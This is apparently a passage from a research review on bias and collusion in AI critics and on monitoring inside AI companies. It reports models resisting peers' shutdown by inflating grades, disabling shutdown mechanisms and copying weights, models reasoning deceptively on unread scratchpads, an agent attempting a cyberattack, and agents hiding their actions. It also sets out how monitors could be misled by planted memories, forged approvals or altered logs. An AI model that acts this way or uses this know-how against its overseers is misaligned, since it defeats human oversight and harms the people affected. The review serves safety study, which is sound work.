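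Distinguishing bias from collusion is harder because the difference depends on what the critic knew. One clue is whether the grade rises when the critic believes nobody will check it. But a careless critic might also try harder when it expects a check, as people do.

### Grades that would shut down another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., ICML 2026) gave critics a reason to be lenient. It tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company, where doing its task honestly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of another AI agent, its "peer". Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

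A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios in detail. Two involve the peer's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

| Task | Result of honest work | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances from A to C | A grade of C, which triggers shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | A score below the threshold for shutdown | Giving a score above the threshold |
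| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | A score below the threshold for shutdown | Switching off the shutdown mechanism |
| Score the answers and shut the peer down if it fails | The critic shuts the peer down | Inflating the score or skipping the shutdown more often when told that nobody was watching |
| Move recent files off a server before it closes | The peer's weights, an older file, disappear | Copying the weights to the other server |
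| Delete the files on a server | The peer's weights disappear | Copying the weights to another server |

The model learned about its past relations with the peer in one of three ways. In one setting, it came across a company file that summarised how well pairs of agents had worked together. In another, its system prompt also mentioned the relationship. In the third, it knew only what it retrieved from a stored memory before starting the task.

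The memory described 47 rounds of trust games, in which two players can share money or keep it. The trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good history, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The researchers chose trust games because the games had nothing to do with the tasks.

A critic can also give too high a grade through ordinary error. To allow for this, the researchers ran the grading tasks without any mention of shutdown and subtracted the rate of inflated grades they found there. If a critic passed a failing peer in 30 of 50 runs with the shutdown policy and in 5 of 50 without it (invented numbers), the result would be

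60% − 10% = 50 percentage points.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers with a bad history. They did so more often when the history was good, at rates of up to 99%. The highest published rates are for actions other than grading. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer with a good history in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%.

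Models inflated grades as well. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Both reasoned this way on a scratchpad that the researchers had told them nobody would read. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is easier to handle because the company knows that it has no grade.

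Two documents could have influenced the grades, and neither contained evidence about the quality of the peer's work. The critic could read about the consequences of a low grade in the company policy, and about the peer's behaviour in unrelated games in the memory. The policy was the same for peers with good and bad histories, so the difference in their grades must come from the history, even though a peer's generosity in a game has no bearing on whether its answer to a maths question is correct.

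The histories were also made up. The agents had never played the games, and each memory began with a false statement that software had generated it from interaction logs. The critics acted on the memories anyway. It seems reasonable to infer that an insider, or an agent with access to a critic's memory, could get a better grade for poor work by writing a flattering history. However, the researchers controlled the whole environment, and nobody has tested such a file against a real company's safeguards.

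A file that portrays the peer badly might do less damage, at least when the peer's work deserves to fail. In the grading scenarios it always did, so a critic biased against the peer could hardly grade the work lower than it deserved. These scenarios don't test whether a bad history would lower the grade of good work.

### The replication and the human colleague

Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with five of the eight models, testing only the kinds of behaviour that had produced statistically significant results in the original. In most scenarios, models again protected peers with good histories more than peers with bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

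Potter's team also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. The direction of the effect looks fairly solid, but a published rate may not apply to the version a company uses today. Reasoning settings also affected the results in the scenarios that involved copying weights, where more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

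One of the replication's tests replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. Across the four models tested, critics did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to one another, since such loyalty should lead critics to protect the AI more.

Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Its possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an over-broad idea of harm picked up in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. Equal treatment of humans fits the over-broad idea of harm quite well, since firing a colleague and deleting one both look like harming somebody, but it also fits role-playing. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the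 research centre behind the experiment, describes "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour, not a claim that the models have genuine intent.

Not every model behaves this way in every test. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 showed three patterns: overriding the shutdown decision, refusing on principle and complying fully.

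#### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Few companies keep trust scores from games between their agents, so a model that finds such a file just before grading an agent listed in it might take the file as part of a fictional scenario and grade to fit the story.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had raised a related concern about earlier experiments, in which models schemed to avoid being shut down. According to Kahn, they found that the scheming almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and that real business prompts hardly ever stress this. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the standard prompt told the model that it didn't need permission to complete its task and couldn't ask for clarification, which may have encouraged it to act on its own judgment.

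The team also moved the two file-copying scenarios into ordinary agent programs, with real folders and servers. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. In 16 cases across 400 runs, an agent inspected the fake weights file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. These runs make the copying harder to dismiss, but they involved no grading.

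Artificial scenarios are poor evidence of how often critics would protect other systems in normal work. They are better evidence of how critics would respond to planted files, because a person who plants a file can make the critic's situation as artificial as they like.

### Knowing what the verdict will lead to

Critics may be more lenient whenever a verdict has serious consequences, whoever they are judging. This could explain some of the leniency toward the peer in Potter and colleagues' grading scenarios. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this without giving the critics any history. They had three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test after adding to the prompt that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal,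 or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

The effect was small. In the detailed results for the two safety benchmarks, the models labelled about 1.6 percentage points fewer answers unsafe on average when the prompt mentioned consequences. (The paper's summary gives an average closer to 3, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The drop was larger for borderline answers. The largest drop on these benchmarks was DeepSeek-R1's, from 33.1% to 23.3% of subtly harmful answers.

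That drop occurred when the prompt mentioned deployment to millions of users, which ought to make a judge stricter. Sympathy for a threatened model can't explain it. The models may judge more leniently when a lot seems to depend on their verdicts.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked properly, because its terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear now and then in reasoning about dangerous chemicals, whatever the prompt.

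### Judging one's own work

The critic can even be the agent itself, because many companies ask an agent to check its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role. The models rated code, risky actions on a computer and several simpler kinds of work.

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues compared three layouts. In the first, the model wrote code and rated it in the same reply. In the second, the code appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the code appeared in the user's first message of a new conversation (a "fresh context").

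They measured how well the ratings separated right code from wrong code with a statistic called AUROC. Pick one correct and one incorrect piece of code at random. The AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(correct rated higher) + ½ P(tie).

AUROC is the chance that a critic rates a correct piece of code above an incorrect one, so a perfect critic scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own code in a fresh context, 0.92 when the code was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. It therefore put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for incorrect code.

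In another test, the models had written code with security flaws after following instructions planted in the project's files. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the layout presented it as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

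The layout of the conversation affected a model's ratings of its own work much more than any statement about who wrote it. When the researchers kept the fresh context and changed only the label, telling the model that it or another model had written the code, its average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten.

The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had actually produced, perhaps because it recognised the work in some way. Layout alone doesn't fully explain the bias, since Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code in the layouts that had misled GPT-5. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help.

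This makes the problem easy to miss in testing. A company often tests its critic on stored examples that people or other models wrote. The critic may do very well on those and much worse when it judges its own output.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they didn't study long sessions, where an agent takes hundreds of steps before a review. Nobody had manipulated a document to cause the bias. A company's own software determines the layout, so an honest company could cause the bias without noticing, just by adding a follow-up question such as "Is this safe to merge?"

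### The case for deliberate collusion

Self-attribution bias requires no dishonesty, but Potter and colleagues' results are harder to classify. A critic that knowingly gives its peer too high a grade in order to save it is shielding the system it judges, which meets the definition of collusion. But the peer played no part in this, and a document that somebody else wrote prompted the critic to do it. A third party could therefore cause collusion by manipulating a critic.

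Theorists worry that misaligned systems might coordinate, covering for each other to pursue a shared goal. Khullar and colleagues summarise one version, in which a monitor declines to report a harmful action because it infers that another copy of itself was responsible. The argument depends on four premises.

1. The critic has a goal that nobody gave it. Potter and colleagues' results support this in a weak form, since the models protected peers without any instruction to do so. But the behaviour may be a reaction to a particular file and not a lasting goal that the model carries from one task to another. The models that complied fully in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also count against treating it as universal.

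2. The agent under review shares the goal, or would help to achieve it. Two copies of one model have identical weights, so any goal that training gave to one, it also gave to the other. On the other hand, a copy with the job of critic might just do that job. Equal protection of human colleagues also suggests that the models were responding to a relationship and not to a shared cause.

3. The critic can recognise an ally and distinguish a real case from a test. Earlier research that Khullar and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and their own results point the same way. Yet telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings. A critic looking for chances to help its copies should have responded to that, unless it suspected that the label was a trick.

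4. The critic can be lenient when it matters without people noticing. Some of the models in Potter and colleagues' experiment graded accurately when they believed that people were watching and inflated scores when they didn't, according to Kahn. But several wrote their reasons on a scratchpad that the researchers could read, and Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its objections. A capable conspirator would do neither.

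The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and the second has the least evidence. For the models tested so far, bias is therefore a better first explanation for a lenient grade than a plan among copies. The evidence on recognition and concealment could soon be out of date, though, because both depend on ability and the strongest current models are more capable than those tested.

Because bias and collusion resemble each other, Khullar and colleagues conclude that a critic that goes easy on its own work isn't necessarily scheming, and that a developer that has ruled out scheming hasn't shown that the critic will judge fairly.

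### Withholding information from the critic

Blinding a critic means withholding information it doesn't need for grading. In the scoring scenarios, the critic didn't need to know about the shutdown policy, because it could report a score of 72 and ordinary software could compare that with the threshold of 80. It also didn't need the history of trust games. With both removed, the critic would have only the answers and the marking instructions, as a maths examiner does.

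A monitor often needs background, as Anthropic found when it restored some context to its permission reviewer. A company could have a blinded critic grade the work first and lock that grade before anyone considers the agent's track record. The record could then affect how closely a person inspects the change, but not whether the code counts as correct. If the stakes are unusually high, the company can raise the pass mark instead of telling the critic about the stakes.

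Hiding the name of the model that did the work is simple but may not achieve much, because stated authorship had little effect on ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested hiding names in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three AI evaluators score a statement and can revise their scores after seeing one another's. Dietrich, who works on the system, measured how far each evaluator moved towards the others' scores with model names visible and hidden.

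Hiding the names only when the evaluators exchanged scores made almost no difference. Hiding them in the notes from the system's fact-checker as well revealed an effect, because the names in the two places had pushed the scores in opposite directions. A company that hides names in one place and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the names don't matter. However, the study covered only 30 statements in one system, and the results varied considerably from run to run.

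A critic might also recognise a model by its style. In an earlier paper, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Dietrich argues that this is unlikely for answers of 100 to 300 words from models with assigned roles, because the role affects the writing more than the model does, but the paper does not test this. A long code change probably offers more clues, and rewriting code to disguise its author could introduce bugs.

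### Using a different model

A critic built on a different model is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. Suppose that a critic misses 10 of 100 bad changes. A second copy of the same model might miss 9 of those 10, so it adds little. A different model might be worse overall, missing 20 of 100, but if its mistakes are unrelated to the first critic's, it will miss only

10 × 0.2 = 2

of the 10. Even if it missed 5 of them, it would be a more useful second reader than the copy. The price is more false alarms. If each critic wrongly rejects 5% of good changes and the company requires both to approve, it could reject up to 10%.

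It is optimistic to assume that different models make unrelated mistakes, because models in peer review tend to make the same errors. Earlier research cited by Khullar and colleagues found that models also favour the output of related models. Two products from one developer may therefore be more alike than their different names suggest.

Dietrich recommends panels of different models, partly because a mixed panel in TRUST reached agreement in 61% of the cases that went to a second round, compared with 30% to 45% for single-model panels. But panels can agree and still be wrong, and political statements have no answer key to check their judgments against.

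Using a different model as the critic looks less promising against the protective behaviour that Potter and colleagues found, since all eight models they tested showed it. If models protect human colleagues about as much as AI ones, a critic from another company may well protect an agent with a good history.

### Judging in a fresh context

Of these measures, starting a new conversation for the review has the clearest evidence. Khullar and colleagues describe self-attribution bias as relatively easy to avoid this way. The main drawback is the extra computation, because a new conversation has to process the transcript again, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse work the model has already done.

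The model is still the same critic in a fresh context, though. If it accepts weekly comparison of backups as good enough when it writes the code, it may well do so again when it reads the code in a new conversation.

Starting a new conversation doesn't keep out background files. The critics in Potter and colleagues' memory setting hadn't done the work they were grading and had no earlier conversation with the peer, but they learned of the relationship from a stored file. Both agent programs in the team's follow-up load such a file automatically when a session starts, so a company that wants an unbiased review has to check what its software adds to a new conversation before the critic reads any code.

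## Monitoring inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI monitors to watch agents that work on the companies' code, safety research and model training. A wrong verdict could do more harm in this setting than in peer review or fact-checking, because a misbehaving agent might sabotage research meant to reveal that a more powerful model is dangerous. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring. The tests GovAI describes at Anthropic and OpenAI use simulated attacks, but GovAI doesn't mention forged tickets or altered specifications.

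### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes several layers of protection for internal use. Monitors read transcripts after agents have acted, including those from training and evaluations. Earlier safeguards include sandboxes, classifiers that can block an action, reviews of code changes, and security around the model weights.

The offline monitors depend mainly on the transcript. OpenAI's monitor reads everything the agent saw, including any misleading tickets or web pages.

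Both companies test their monitors on transcripts that show harmful things a misaligned agent might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often they reach a person. Later filters can discard a flag, and people read very few flagged transcripts.

Suppose that monitors cover 90% of agents' work and flag 95% of the attacks they read. The filters keep 80% of those flags, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them. With these invented numbers, the share of attacks that somebody recognises is

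0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 62%.

A company that published only the monitor's flag rate would report 95%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI thinks this is weak evidence that the monitor catches most harmful runs, if employees catch only the obvious ones. For example, if 20 of 100 harmful runs were obvious, employees might flag only those 20. A monitor that flagged the same 20 and 10 of the subtle ones would still miss 70 runs.

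GovAI wants companies to report each stage of monitoring separately: how much of their models' output they monitor, how many simulated attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It also wants the simulated attacks to resemble real ones, because these figures mean little otherwise.

Outsiders also can't tell who would act on bad results. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes gaps in the public record about who can pause or restrict a model. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't identify who is responsible for doing so, although the company may well have assigned someone.

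A company could have its own auditors examine the monitoring. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes logging, monitoring and incident response among what such auditors might check. Internal auditors could inspect records that outsiders never see, though they would still work for the company.

### What a control evaluation can show

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the monitored model were trying to cause harm. It doesn't require determining the model's actual goals, so a company that can't show its agents are trustworthy might still be able to show that its monitors would catch an untrustworthy one.

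A monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the simulated attacks used to test it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used. They kept the agent's ordinary tasks and the harmful goals the same throughout, but found miss rates from 0.5% to 23.0%, depending on how they produced the attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, gives 0.2% as the lowest rate for successful attacks.

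Out of 1,000 successful attacks, a monitor might miss 2 in an easy test and 230 in a harder one. A company could truthfully report only the first figure, and readers would have no way to know about the second. Comparing two companies' miss rates is equally risky unless both used the same attacks.

Even the highest figure may look tolerable if an agent has to get past the monitor repeatedly. At a miss rate of 23%, five independent attempts would all succeed with probability

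0.23⁵ ≈ 0.06%.

But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. If a monitor accepts a bad excuse once, it may accept the same excuse the next four times.

The highest figure may also differ from the miss rate in real use. Griffin and colleagues warn that simulated attacks can contain oddities that real ones would lack, and that these affect the monitor's verdicts. A company therefore needs a separate argument that its simulations resemble the behaviour it fears. For example, a test without forged approvals is poor evidence of how a monitor would treat them. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to make such an argument convincing.

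Testers with access to the real system can avoid some of this guesswork. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test inside OpenAI that found new weaknesses in its monitoring. The test covered the system as it stood in July, when OpenAI was already changing it.

### Checking the company's own account

Outside reviewers of a company's monitoring often have to rely on what the company wrote about it. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that part of the report in October. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua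 and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

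Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. The review is more credible because it was published with its criticisms intact. But when a company can veto reviews, the absence of bad ones is hard to interpret, because the public might not learn about a review the company had blocked.

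A reviewer who sees more than the report can catch mistakes in it. METR (2026) had additional non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

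A company can also give readers the wrong impression with a defensible statement. The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that a higher true figure was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Many readers of the public version would have imagined a figure further below 2.

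The table shows how each check relies on documents that somebody else has shaped.

| Who checks | What they judge | What they mainly read | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | An agent's behaviour | The transcript | The agent, and whoever wrote the material it read |
| Human reviewer | Flagged behaviour | The flag and the transcript | The monitor and the agent |
| Company risk staff | The monitoring system | Test results and incident reports | Colleagues who run the tests and investigate incidents |
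| Outside reviewer | The company's case that risk is low | The company's risk report | The company |
| The public | Whether to believe the company | Published reports and reviews | The company and the reviewer |

An error near the top of this table can affect every stage below it. If the monitor accepts a false approval, it raises no flag and no person reads the transcript. The risk staff then have no incident to report, and the outside reviewer reads that six months passed without one. Everyone after the monitor may have reasoned correctly from a record that contained no sign of trouble.

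Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a reviewer who reads only the assessment can't find incidents that the assessment omits.

### Evaluators with direct access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. This comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, since a bank can't choose its regulator.

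METR worked inside AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

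Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also found the programme much more restrictive than promised. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research describes "scoped rules of access" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

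| Assessment | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August report | The internal report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Company equipment, office space and internal tools | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
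| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

The restriction on internal-only models matters for monitoring inside OpenAI because those may be the most capable models its agents use. Transluce can examine at least one, and OpenAI's independent Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, but the public will read only about released models. Transluce can also ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

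Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an employee told it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. This rule stops rumours and misunderstandings from appearing as findings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions.

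Evaluators can get more access without the public seeing more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. METR therefore depends less on the company's account than it did when it had only a report, but readers have to trust METR instead.

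This trust seems reasonable, partly because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Access is also of little use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who argues that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat when the model and the data are private.

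All of these arrangements are voluntary. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute can't force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Evaluators who expect to need access again may hesitate to criticize a company harshly, although METR's criticisms suggest that this pressure hasn't silenced it.

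Even an evaluator with direct access to the raw logs will be misled if an agent has altered them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, proposes treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as "untrusted input". Rein also wants companies to protect the software that records and displays this text as carefully as their most important security systems.

In practice, the monitor wouldn't treat an agent's claim to have run a test as a test result, and the agent couldn't edit its own log. Signed logs could help reveal later changes, but the monitor would still have to read the untrusted text.

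### An argument for catastrophic risk

The worry that a misleading document could contribute to a catastrophe inside an AI company rests on five premises. Bracketed notes show where the evidence is direct and where it relies on analogy.

1. AI monitors guard high-stakes work. (Direct.)
2. Agents or insiders can write what the monitors read. (Direct for transcripts, analogy for most other documents.)
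3. Such text can change a monitor's verdict. (Mostly analogy.)
4. Other safeguards would not catch the error. (Direct, but limited to incidents that somebody noticed.)
5. Someone or something would try. (Direct for harmful acts by agents, analogy for planting evidence to deceive a company's monitor.)

All five have to hold in the same case. Suppose the probabilities are 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 30%, where each assumes that the earlier premises are true. Then the probability of all five is

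0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 2%.

These numbers are invented, and changing the fourth from 20% to 60% would triple the result. Progress in AI could also raise several of the probabilities at once, because an agent capable enough to write a convincing false record would probably be better at getting past other safeguards too.

#### AI monitors guard high-stakes work

Companies already use agents for safety research and model training, and Anthropic's case that the risk is low relies partly on monitoring. In its August report, Anthropic argues that other layers of protection would probably also help prevent a catastrophe from known forms of misalignment.

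Jurkovic and colleagues' review weakens this premise for current models. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, a monitor's failure today probably wouldn't lead to a catastrophe. This is less reassuring about next year's models, whose safety may depend more on monitoring.

Monitors don't cover every agent. Anthropic's report discloses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources (listed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A saboteur wouldn't need to plant evidence where no monitor was watching. Closing such gaps would reduce the total risk, but safety would then depend more on how monitors interpret documents.

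#### Agents or insiders can write what monitors read

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a typical monitor reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text that agent uses to plan them. The agent produces both, so it necessarily writes part of its own transcript, but it can't freely invent an action when separate software records what it did.

An agent needs edit permission to change a specification, a ticket or a stored log. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes METR's work inside Anthropic, which found that agents had expansive permissions. Such permissions make it more likely that an agent can reach these files, but they don't prove that it can edit the ones its monitor relies on. Companies could give the monitor separate copies of the files that the agent can't reach.

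The best evidence about insiders comes from the unauthorised edits to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. This is only an analogy, because a company might protect its monitor's rules much better than a chatbot's prompt.

#### Such text can change a verdict

Most of the evidence on this risk comes from outside AI companies. In one study, text planted in telemetry led AI repair agents to adopt harmful repairs. In another, invented histories led critic models to protect other models. Neither study tested a monitor at an AI company, and such a monitor may be harder to mislead.

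METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who took the place of an AI agent inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit. This is direct evidence about a real company's monitors, though not about planted documents in particular. Griffin and colleagues' results are not specific to planted documents either, because a monitor can miss a well-hidden attack without believing anything false that the agent wrote.

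Agents sometimes write misleading explanations without any apparent plan to fool a monitor. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

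A monitor that accepted the claim that the target was simulated would see a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such justifications could make monitoring harder, but this does not establish how often they would change a monitor's verdict. A monitor could also ignore the justification and check whether the target was simulated, if it had an independent way to do so.

#### Other safeguards would not catch the error

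The strongest evidence against this premise comes from recent incidents, which Rein notes left significant traces in agents' reasoning, logs and other records. Rein thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Taylor, in a personal assessment, also thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

OpenAI's disclosures include a case in which its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That is a long time if the agent is doing something irreversible. Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because evidence found afterwards helps only if there is still time to act on it.

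These incidents are also a biased sample, because incidents that leave evidence are more likely to be noticed. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and leave clear traces in 40 cases. If investigators find only those 40, every known incident will have left clear traces, even though most incidents did not. Nobody knows what share of incidents actually leave clear traces, and the known cases can't establish it.

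A careful company can overlook a missing safeguard for most of a year. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier intended to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifier wasn't monitoring internal agents, so this case is only an analogy for failures of internal monitoring.

Some safeguards would fail together because they rely on the same documents. A human reviewer who reads the same false ticket as the monitor may make the same mistake, whereas a sandbox that blocks network access does so regardless of what the ticket says. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model has a pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has discovered.

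The evidence on agents' carelessness may not last either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

#### Someone or something would try

The Mythos 5 incident is direct evidence that an agent can attempt serious harm in the real world. In the simulations, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was especially prominent in this model.

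However, the model was taking part in a security test, and its poorly founded belief that the targets were simulated may have influenced what it did. An agent that attacks while pursuing an assigned task is dangerous, but it differs from one that plants a false approval to disable a company's safeguards. The incident is better evidence that agents will attempt harmful actions than that they will deceive monitors.

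METR studied four companies and concluded that agents at all of them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI systems pursue their own goals outside the company's control. But it also found that the agents were bad at important parts of the process, which prevented meaningful damage for the time being. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that some agents tried to hide what they had done, and that METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

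Someone has already circumvented xAI's review of prompt changes, and malware authors have written text addressed to AI scanners. Neither was trying to cause a catastrophe, which is presumably a much rarer aim than influencing a chatbot or stealing passwords. But one insider at a leading AI company could have far more access than an outsider with the same intentions.

Misleading a monitor can have catastrophic results even if the agent doesn't intend them. An overeager agent might write that a team had approved switching off a security check, just so it could finish a job on time. If the monitor accepted this claim, the check would still be off when a more dangerous agent came along.

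## How to establish where a record came from

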